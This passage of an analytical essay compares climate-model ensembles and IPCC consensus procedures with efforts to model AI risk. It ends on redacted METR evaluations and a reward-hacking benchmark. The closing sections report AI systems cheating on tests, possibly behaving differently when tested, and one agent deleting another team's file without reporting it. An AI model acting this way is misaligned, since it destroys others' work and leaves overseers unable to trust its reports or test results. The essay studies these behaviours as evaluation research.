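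implied transient response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

The most famous of them, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing also grew about 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, within the margin of error.

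The correction raised the count from 10 to 14, but the average skill score stayed at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The correction helped some projections and hurt others, so the higher count is weaker support for the models' physics than it seems. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. The two errors offset each other, so their projected temperatures were about right.

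Hausfather and colleagues find the skill of the 1970s projections particularly impressive, because scientists then had little observational evidence of warming. They found that the models did not generally overestimate or underestimate warming. This record supports the basic claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet at roughly the expected rate. It is much weaker evidence that today's models get regional rainfall or cloud feedbacks right, because the comparison covers only global temperature and most of the old models were far simpler.

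### The hot models

The argument about model democracy became urgent around 2019, when the first CMIP6 results arrived. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, calculated the climate sensitivity of 27 new models. The range had widened from 2.1–4.7°C in CMIP5 to 1.8–5.6°C, and the average had risen from 3.3°C to 3.9°C. Ten models were above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's range at the time.

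Most of the change came from low clouds outside the tropics. In the new models these clouds shrank more as the planet warmed, and the extra sunlight reflected by the remaining clouds offset less of the loss. The average low-cloud feedback rose from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Lowering λ by the same 0.12, from 1.2 to 1.08, raises the climate sensitivity given by the earlier formula, 4/λ, from 3.3°C to 3.7°C.

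Some of these changes came from attempts to make the clouds more realistic. Many real clouds contain liquid water that is well below freezing, but older models had too much ice instead. As the climate warms, ice in clouds turns into droplets, which reflect more sunlight and slow the warming. This effect is weaker in a model that starts with less ice, so the model warms more. Because the changes were meant to correct a known error, scientists couldn't dismiss the hot models as simply badly built.

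The increase in average climate sensitivity was not statistically significant when Zelinka and colleagues counted each modelling centre only once. But Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution in recent coupled model*, concluded from a second comparison that random sampling did not explain the shift.

Meanwhile, evidence from outside the ensemble counted against the most sensitive models. Several studies found that these models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too. In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues published a review, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, that combined evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates.

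For each possible climate sensitivity, the team worked out how probable each kind of evidence would be if that value were true, then combined the results using Bayes' rule. A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence. The best evidence against values above 4.5°C came from the last ice age, because a planet that sensitive should have cooled more than Earth did. The analysis gave a two-thirds probability that the sensitivity was between 2.6°C and 3.9°C. When the team varied its assumptions, this range stayed within 2.3°C to 4.5°C.

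Combining evidence in this way narrows the range only if the three kinds are largely independent, and the same problem arises with models. The average of three independent estimates, each with a typical error of 1°C, has a typical error of 0.58°C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average has a typical error of 0.73°C. Sherwood and colleagues took few feedback values directly from climate models, but they used models to help interpret all three kinds of evidence. They acknowledged that a mistake in the models could affect all three and compound, and examined how much this might matter.

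*The latest global climate models present challenges for generating climate projections*, a briefing note from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that 17 CMIP6 models fell above the review's two-thirds range and only five fell below it.

### What the IPCC did in 2021

The IPCC's authors sided with the wider evidence and showed the CMIP6 models' sensitivities only for comparison. The IPCC's range became narrower just as the models' range became wider:

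| Estimate of climate sensitivity | Range | What the range means |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Judgement, with no stated probability |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | At least a two-thirds chance |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | At least a two-thirds chance |
| CMIP5 models | 2.1–4.7°C | Lowest to highest model |
| CMIP6 models | 1.8–5.6°C | Lowest to highest model |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | Two-thirds chance |
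| | 2.3–4.7°C | Nine-in-ten chance |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | At least a two-thirds chance |
| | 2–5°C | At least a nine-in-ten chance |

The IPCC also needed projections that matched the new range. It averaged the results of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit the observed warming. It then combined this average with the output of an emulator, a very simple climate model that runs in moments. The emulator was set to the new estimate of climate sensitivity. The result, which the IPCC calls "assessed" warming, was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower in 2100 than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the scenario.

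This solved the problem for global temperature, but the IPCC published adjusted figures only for that and sea level, which left other researchers without any. Those studying crop failures or floods need daily weather in particular places, which an emulator can't supply, so many went back to the raw models and weighted them equally.

In May 2022, Zeke Hausfather and other climate scientists warned about this in *Nature*. Their comment, *Climate simulations* (2022), urged other researchers to follow the IPCC in weighting models by how well they fit the rest of the evidence. As an example of what could go wrong, Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* cites a study of mass extinction in the oceans that used projections of about 18°C of warming by 2300, which scientists consider extremely unlikely.

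The Carbon Brief article, by the same group, offers two remedies. One is to drop every model whose transient response is outside the IPCC's two-thirds range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. The average of the remaining models comes close to the IPCC's assessed warming, but dropping the others discards 40% of the ensemble. Some of the discarded models may be good at simulating other things, such as the risk of drought in the American southwest, which has little to do with a model's sensitivity.

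Alternatively, researchers can compare the models' results at 2°C of warming instead of in 2100. They use the years from each model in which its simulated world is about 2°C warmer, whenever those occur. A hot model reaches 2°C early, but its projections of floods and heatwaves at that temperature are still usable. Policymakers still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C, and the speed of warming can affect some of the results.

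Three months later *Nature* published a reply, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022). Hausfather's group also wanted to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, so the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Those outcomes can dominate a calculation of risk. If a very sensitive climate has a 5% chance and would do ten times the damage of a less sensitive one, it accounts for about a third of the expected damage. The better objection to the raw average is that it gives hot models far more weight than their probability justifies.

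### Doubts about the cool models

Later evidence also counts against models with low climate sensitivity. Satellite measurements of the planet's energy balance since 2001 show that the Earth has been gaining heat at an increasing rate. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* that low-sensitivity models, especially those below 2.5°C, fail to reproduce this trend. The Earth is absorbing more sunlight and sending more heat to space than these models simulate. The record covers little more than two decades, and cleaner air has also let in more sunlight, so the result casts doubt on these models but does not rule them out. It agrees with Sherwood and colleagues' finding that low sensitivity values are hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

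Recent warming is also a flawed basis for marking down the hot models, because the models did not simulate the cool eastern Pacific, which held back global warming for decades. Kyle Armour and colleagues argued in 2024 that estimates of climate sensitivity based on recent warming are therefore too low. When they gave models the observed pattern of sea temperatures, even highly sensitive ones warmed at about the observed rate. This weakens one of the main reasons for giving those models little weight, including in Brunner and colleagues' scheme, where the warming trend makes up half the score for skill. It does not affect the evidence from the last ice age. If the eastern Pacific starts to catch up with the warming elsewhere, some of the models that scored badly on the years to 2014 could score much better on later years.

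## How the IPCC turns many models into one statement

Weights and constraints narrow a range, but somebody still has to decide how far to trust the result. The IPCC has teams of scientists decide, then asks governments to approve the wording of a summary. In 2013, for example, it reported that under its highest emissions scenario the world would "likely" warm by 2.6°C to 4.8°C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The scientists took this range from the models in CMIP's fifth phase and judged it "likely". Governments approved both the range and the word in Stockholm that September.

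### From published runs to an approved summary

Governments first agree on an outline for each report. They and observer organisations then nominate scientists, and the IPCC's Bureau, an elected group of climate experts from all regions, chooses the authors. The 2013 report on physical science had 209 lead authors and 50 review editors. The team for the chapter on long-term projections calculated the average and spread of the warming across the models' runs. It then read the published research on how far to trust those figures.

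Drafts go through three rounds of review. Experts comment first, then experts and governments together, then governments alone (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)*, 2026). In 2013 the three rounds brought in 21,400, 31,422 and 1,855 comments, respectively. Authors must answer every comment from the first two rounds, and review editors check that they have dealt with the serious ones.

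Governments accept the full chapters without editing them, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates see each sentence on a screen and can ask for changes. Chapter authors are in the room and can refuse any wording that their chapter does not support. Small groups work on disputed sentences, and a sentence passes only when no government still objects.

When people call the outcome a consensus, they mix three kinds of agreement. Scientific agreement means that different groups using different methods have published compatible results. Author consensus is one chapter team's shared judgement of what that research supports, which can be that the research is divided. Government consent means only that no delegation in the room blocked the sentence.

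Governments can withhold consent even when the scientists agree. In April 2014, governments approving the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income, because some feared the groupings would be used against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the underlying report, but most policymakers read only the summary.

Government approval is still useful, because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026) also notes that international court rulings have quoted IPCC reports. But approval is weak evidence that a sentence is true, since delegates can delete or soften a finding for reasons unrelated to the science.

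### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors express their judgement in a fixed vocabulary called calibrated language. The version used since the 2013 report has two scales and comes from guidance that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010.

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, and has five levels from very low to very high. To choose a level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least. The guidance has no formula for the combinations in between, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance.

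Likelihood is a probability, and authors normally use it only when their confidence is high enough to support a number:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
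| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales separate things that an ensemble tends to mix up. If 30 models that share a cloud formula all project less rain in some region, agreement is high, but the evidence may be only medium because the models are so alike. The IPCC could then report medium confidence and give no probability. It still has to judge how alike the models are without help from the scales.

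The guidance also warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view once somebody has expressed it and then become overconfident in it, and that they stay too close to the numbers in the previous report. It suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, which would at least keep their first judgements independent.

Readers do not always interpret the words as the IPCC intends. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they thought sentences from the 2007 report conveyed. People gave "very likely" a probability much closer to 50% than the IPCC did, even when they could consult the table of definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

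### Why a 90% range became "likely"

For the 2013 finding, the authors had 39 models. Their average warming was 3.7°C and their standard deviation was 0.7°C. If the results follow a bell curve, 90% of them should lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the average:

3.7 ± 1.64 × 0.7 = about 2.6°C to 4.8°C

The IPCC called the range covering 90% of the ensemble "likely", meaning at least a 66% chance, rather than "very likely", to allow for uncertainties that the spread leaves out. For instance, the modellers had supplied carbon dioxide as concentrations, so the spread left out uncertainty about carbon uptake. The IPCC was similarly cautious about the transient climate response. The middle 90% of the models covered 1.2°C to 2.4°C. After considering observed warming and other evidence, it judged nearly the same range, 1°C to 2.5°C, to be only "likely".

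The change of word considerably widens the implied range of warming. If warming follows a bell curve and has exactly a 66% chance of falling between 2.6°C and 4.8°C, its standard deviation is about 1.2°C and its 90% range is 1.7°C to 5.7°C. The chance of more than 4.8°C of warming rises from one in 20 to about one in six. By Jewson and Hawkins's method, widening the spread this much corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 between the models.

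The IPCC used judgement instead of making such a calculation, and because "likely" means 66% or more, the true range could be narrower than this. The downgrade was sensible, given how much models share. Its weakness is that readers learn to expect more surprises but not how large they could be. By 2021 the IPCC no longer relied on the models alone, and it published "very likely" ranges for its "assessed" projections.

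### The sea-level range of 2007

In its 2007 report the IPCC had faced a harder problem, because the models left out a process that could dominate the result. Ice sheets lose ice through melting at the surface and through glaciers that flow into the sea. Floating ice shelves hold many of these glaciers back. When the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica broke up in 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up within months. Satellites also showed glaciers accelerating in Greenland. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce these changes, so the IPCC had no trusted method for projecting them.

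The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. This assumed that the extra ice flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate. The report stated in a table heading that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, and added in the text that the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if the flow grew in line with global temperature. It also said that larger values were possible and that too little was known to give an upper bound.

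All of this was accurate, but a number travels further than the heading above it. The top of the previous report's range had been 0.88 metres, so a casual reader could conclude that the danger had shrunk:

| IPCC report | Projected rise, all scenarios | Treatment of faster ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m by 2100 | Leaves out possible changes in West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m by the 2090s | Holds the extra flow at the 1993–2003 rate |
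| 2013 | 0.28–0.98 m by 2100 | Includes an estimate of faster flow |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m by 2100 | Includes it, and describes a more extreme case separately |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the scenarios, starting dates and probabilities differ. The 2007 projections also ended earlier and included less uncertainty from some other sources, so ice flow does not explain the whole drop from 2001. But the top of the range rose by about 0.4 metres in the next report, and the new treatment of ice was one of the main reasons.

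### Does consensus hide the extremes?

Michael Oppenheimer, who had been an IPCC author, and three colleagues discussed the sea-level case in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007). They accepted that consensus had been useful when governments needed to know whether greenhouse gases were warming the planet. By 2007 governments had that answer and needed to know what could go badly wrong. Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that when experts look for numbers they can all accept, they tend to leave out whatever they cannot agree how to model, and that an agreed number, once published, anchors later work. They wanted the IPCC to give more weight to observations, ancient climates and theory where models were weak, and to report disagreements among experts openly.

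Some 2007 authors thought ice loss could be much faster, others doubted it, and no method existed to settle the matter, but they could all agree to leave the number out. Each step was defensible, and no one had to suppress anything for the range to omit the outcome coastal planners most needed to know about.

Looking more broadly in 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer compared earlier predictions with what happened later, in cases including sea level, Arctic sea ice and the ozone hole. They found that scientists had more often been too cautious than too alarming. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms. Researchers value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic claim that turns out wrong harms a reputation more than a timid one does. If they are right, replacing the government delegates would not fix the problem,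 because the caution starts with the scientists who write the reports.

The evidence for a general cautious bias is weaker than the evidence for one about ice. Brysse and her colleagues relied on a few cases, several of them chosen because something had surprised scientists. Hausfather and colleagues checked old temperature projections and found no overall bias in either direction. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found that the IPCC's sea-level projection from the mid-1990s was close to the actual rise. Its middle estimate was about 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose 9. However, the projection underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, which other errors partly offset. The cautious bias is therefore most believable for poorly understood processes that could have dramatic effects.

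The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Its 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This was badly wrong and rested on a source outside the scientific literature. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in the report uncorrected.

After that error came to light, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its 2010 review judged the process successful overall but found weaknesses relevant to both kinds of mistake. It asked lead authors to document that they had considered the range of scientific views, and review editors to make sure that genuine controversies appeared in the text. It also criticised the 2007 impacts summary for giving high confidence to statements that were too vague to test or had little evidence behind them. The guidance on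 confidence and likelihood published later that year took up several of these points, and told authors to pay attention to the unlikely outcomes in the tails of a distribution.

The 2021 report went further and used storylines to describe low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. In the sea-level storyline, Antarctic ice shelves break up early, tall ice cliffs at the coast collapse under their own weight, and Greenland melts faster than most models project. With very high emissions, the sea could rise by nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. The IPCC had low confidence in these figures but said it could not rule them out. The summary that governments approved included them alongside the likely range, which reached about 1 metre by 2100.

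This answers much of the 2007 criticism. An engineer designing a flood barrier can now test the design against a rise of 2 metres, whereas the 2007 table gave 0.59 metres and a warning. But a storyline has no probability attached, so the engineer cannot calculate whether protection against the extra metre is worth its cost. Authors also have to think of an outcome before they can describe it, so storylines help them report known gaps in the models but not errors that nobody has noticed.

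### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The consensus rule that allows every government to endorse an IPCC summary also allows a few governments to block the IPCC's other decisions. Since January 2024, its members have tried to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. They failed for the sixth time at Addis Ababa in October 2026.

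The argument is about the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN summit in late 2028. Countries use the stocktake in setting their next climate targets. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables left on the table in Addis Ababa:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Reports due before the summit |
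|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Even the fastest of these would miss part of the stocktake, because its technical phase ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three reports by April, but that option was dropped.

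*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, arguing that a slower schedule would protect scientific quality, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part. India told the Addis Ababa session that it was concerned about the participation of scientists from developing countries. Saudi Arabia objected to a work plan driven by the political priorities of a few, and supported the dates in the third option.

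The case for more time has some merit. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years under the faster options, and a small ministry would have to review several long drafts almost at once. But many of the poorest countries, which have the fewest reviewers, are asking for the faster options. A delay would also suit governments that would rather not face new findings during the stocktake. Their stated reasons may still be true, but this possible motive is a good reason to ask whether more help with reviewing would satisfy them.

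The dispute has spread to the IPCC's routine business. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, members could not approve the minutes of three earlier meetings. Germany and France wanted the minutes to show which countries had said what. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India replied that the IPCC works by consensus, so the number of countries for or against a position does not matter. Minutes written on that principle would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether one country had objected or half of them had.

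Who attends also matters. Representatives of 106 of the 195 members attended in Bangkok. The Addis Ababa session overran, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended it after many delegations from poor countries and small islands had left (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). Before the session resumed online in December, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part.

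By then the IPCC was close to losing permission to spend money, because some countries objected to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, had reported in November that scientists working on the reports had warned about funding and dates in an open letter. Early on 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off deciding the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" and said the work would go on under very difficult conditions. On 7 December, Carbon Brief described the budget as only partial and quoted Skea calling it a "severe compromise".

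The United States played little part in the argument over dates but has made the money problem worse. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from the IPCC, along with 65 other international bodies. The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so a country withdraws by staying away and not paying. The US began doing both in 2025, when it contributed nothing and missed two sessions, its first absences since 1988. Carbon Brief calculates that the US had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, around $67 million. The US government nominated no scientists, but 55 of the authors work at US institutions, and universities and charities have raised money for their travel. While it stays away, the government has no say in the wording of the summaries and does not approve their contents.

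In April, Skea had told Carbon Brief that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable before the end of 2026. The Singapore meeting comes too late for that, so at least one of the three reports will not be ready for the 2028 summit unless the writing goes faster than he expected.

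## What could play the part of the models in alignment

The IPCC can grade its confidence and argue over wording because climate modellers have already supplied forecasts for it to assess. Alignment researchers who want to copy the arrangement first need something that makes forecasts. The argument for copying climate modelling has five premises:

1. Nobody can test the system before it arrives, so people have to rely on forecasts.
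2. Several models predict the same quantity under the same conditions.
3. The models' errors are at least partly independent.
4. Some record exists to score the models on.
5. The models' builders publish their results, so others can check them.

If all five hold, a field can learn more from many models than from its favourite one. Climate science meets some of them better than others. CMIP provides common conditions and open results, and old projections give the models a short track record, but the models have too much in common for their errors to be fully independent.

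The first premise is true of AI, but less strictly than of the climate. Developers can test each system between training and release, and they can train small systems to try out an idea, while climate scientists have only one planet and can't run trials on it. But developers can't test how a system more capable than today's will act once people depend on it.

### Three candidates

AI risk models are the closest match to climate models. An AI risk model is an explicit account of how an AI system could lead to harm and how likely that is. Like a climate model, it describes something outside itself, and the description can turn out to be wrong.

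Alignment methods, such as training a system on human approval or restricting what it can reach, are a worse match because they are meant to change what happens, while climate models predict it. They are like dams upstream of a town, which protect against floods but produce no forecasts to average. Independence still matters, but for safety rather than evidence. Suppose that either of two dams could hold back a flood alone, and that each has a 10% chance of failing. Both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if whatever breaks one always breaks the other.

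Developers and evaluators also use AI systems to judge other AI systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such judge, a monitor that read through what AI systems did during tests and labelled any cheating. Several judges could give separate verdicts on the same record. They would resemble several thermometers in one room, because they measure what has already happened.

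Spread and truth mean something different in each case:

| Candidate | What the spread would be | What the truth would be |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk models | Different estimates of the harm in one specified situation | The harm that occurs in that situation |
| Alignment methods | Different amounts of protection | Nothing for the methods to converge on, since each one either works or fails |
| AI judges | Different verdicts on the same behaviour | What the AI system actually did |

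### Two ways to model AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of AI risk models, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The models deal mostly with people misusing AI, for example to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. They cover only part of the risk of losing control of an AI system, which is the risk closest to alignment. The paper compares two frameworks, and the makers of both are among its authors, so the comparison is well informed but not neutral.

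The scenario-based framework, which Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025, breaks a harm into steps. Modellers choose a representative attack and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They start from historical data, then ask experts how far an AI system with given test scores would change each number. In an invented example, 100 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 150 and the chance of success to 4%, the expected loss becomes $30 million. Because the experts are unsure of their estimates, the modellers give each input a range and draw values from the ranges many times to get a range of annual losses.

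The other framework, which Krystal Jackson and others published in 2026, estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that requires action, such as pausing a release. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The diagram also includes defences, so modellers can see how much a better one would help. But the tables grow fast, from eight rows for an effect with three yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for one with ten. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

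One framework therefore produces an amount of money and the other a probability. This difference fails the second premise, but modellers could fix it. They can use the range of annual losses to calculate the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year, and they could build a network to estimate the same chance. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses $1 billion of damage as one of its thresholds for a catastrophe. An intercomparison would also have to specify the AI system, the attackers and the defences, much as CMIP specifies greenhouse gases. Even then, Jackson and colleagues expect difficulty in comparing results from risk models that are built differently.

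### The case for having several

The workshop participants came close to agreeing that the field needs many risk models, partly because people ask different questions. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is accurate near that threshold, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that shows how each safeguard reduces harm.

The other reason is the one climate scientists give. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence, and that disagreement reveals which assumptions matter most. They add that two models may give very different figures for annual damage but rank safeguards in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

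The point about ranking is sound, and it has a parallel in climate science, where models that project too much warming can still give usable projections of droughts and floods. But models with different structures can still make the same errors. Two risk models that rely on the same test scores and the same few experts will share any errors in those sources. AI systems have also been tried as stand-ins for experts in the scenario-based framework, so rival models could end up using estimates from the same AI system. If the errors of ten risk models had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent models.

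Jackson and colleagues explicitly appeal to climate science, which they say combines models through Bayesian model averaging. The IPCC did not produce its projections that way, either under "model democracy" or when it adjusted them in 2021. The two works they cite for their claim are a general statistics tutorial and a study of weather forecasts.

The mistake matters because the averaging that the paper recommends depends on a record of past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Weather forecasters have a long record of this kind and can use it to estimate each model's weight. People who model AI catastrophes have none, as the paper explains elsewhere. The Charney committee of 1979 is a better precedent. It too had only two models, and it relied on judgement to put a range around their average.

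### Scoring a forecast of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for risk models into test results, past incidents and expert judgement, and find problems with all three. Tests can show what an AI system can do, but not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. Incident records depend on who chooses to report, and they often leave out which tools the attackers used. Few experts know both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice, and even they need data to calibrate their guesses.

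Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent. This is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent and 50% of the time when they all succeed or fail together. Checking for such links takes a lot of work, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

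In principle, modellers could back-test a risk model by running it on past years and comparing the results with what happened. But even for cyberattacks, the best documented of these risks, sources differ widely on how much damage was done, and the main public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. The baseline is also disappearing, because once most attackers use AI in some way, nobody will be able to observe how they would have done without it.

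Models of catastrophic risk have nothing to be back-tested against. Suppose one model gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. A year without a disaster favours the lower estimate by 0.99 to 0.9, or 1.1 to 1. Ten such years favour it by only 2.6 to 1, even if the risk stays constant.

The subject of an AI risk model is unlikely to stay constant while AI systems change so quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security company, lists reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 on five new systems. Researchers could check a climate projection from 1970 against later decades because the physics had not changed, but a risk model built around the AI systems of 2024 may describe systems that few people still use. One advantage of this turnover is that a forecast about the next system can be scored within months.

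The workshop participants also distrusted test results because an AI system, unlike the climate, may recognise a test and change its behaviour. AISI treats its measured rates of cheating in tests as minimums, since its monitor may miss some cases. Such errors would affect every risk model that uses the results.

AI risks also depend on what people forecast. If a risk model predicts a wave of attacks and companies strengthen their defences in response, the attacks may never come, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise. Climate scientists deal with a slower version of this problem by making projections conditional on emissions, and they can later check those projections against records of the actual forcing. AI forecasters could likewise state which safeguards they assume, but checking their forecasts would require a record of which safeguards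 were actually in place. Attackers are harder to account for because they adapt too and don't publish their plans.

### Who can see the evidence

Unlike CMIP's open archive, much of the best evidence about AI development is inside companies, which decide who sees it.

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased systems, forecasts for a future system, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

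METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this conclusion but omits a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, cut that evidence and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which ones depended on missing material, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

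Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't repeat the analysis. This is a serious loss because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When climate data are open to several interpretations, other groups can download the data and analyze them themselves.

METR and Anthropic sometimes interpreted the evidence differently. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its systems and gave METR a fuller private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed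 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July systems was low, but thought those systems might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders know that the two disagreed but have little basis for deciding who was right.

Secrecy also makes forecasts harder to score. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That was much too low if METR's central estimate of two times is right, but the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's. The outcome is itself an estimate based largely on redacted data, so nobody outside the two organisations can score the forecast properly.

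Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves weight, because details of how to speed up AI research might help a rival build something dangerous. A climate modelling centre doesn't run that risk when it publishes its simulated rainfall. The workshop participants had a similar worry about risk models, since a detailed account of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker. They favoured publishing the broad findings and sharing the details only with trusted technical bodies.

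A closed arrangement could keep some of the value of having several groups. If three evaluators saw the same confidential data and each wrote down an estimate before talking to the others, the public would at least learn how far apart the estimates were. That would be better than a single estimate but well short of CMIP, because the company would still choose the data and the evaluators.

### A common test that compares AI systems

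Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, looks more like CMIP at first sight. It covers 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and has reports on 78 AI systems. Anyone may reuse the charts and the data behind them, but the company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get credit for it. Each AI system works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. In one case, an AI system assigned to free space on a shared disk deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

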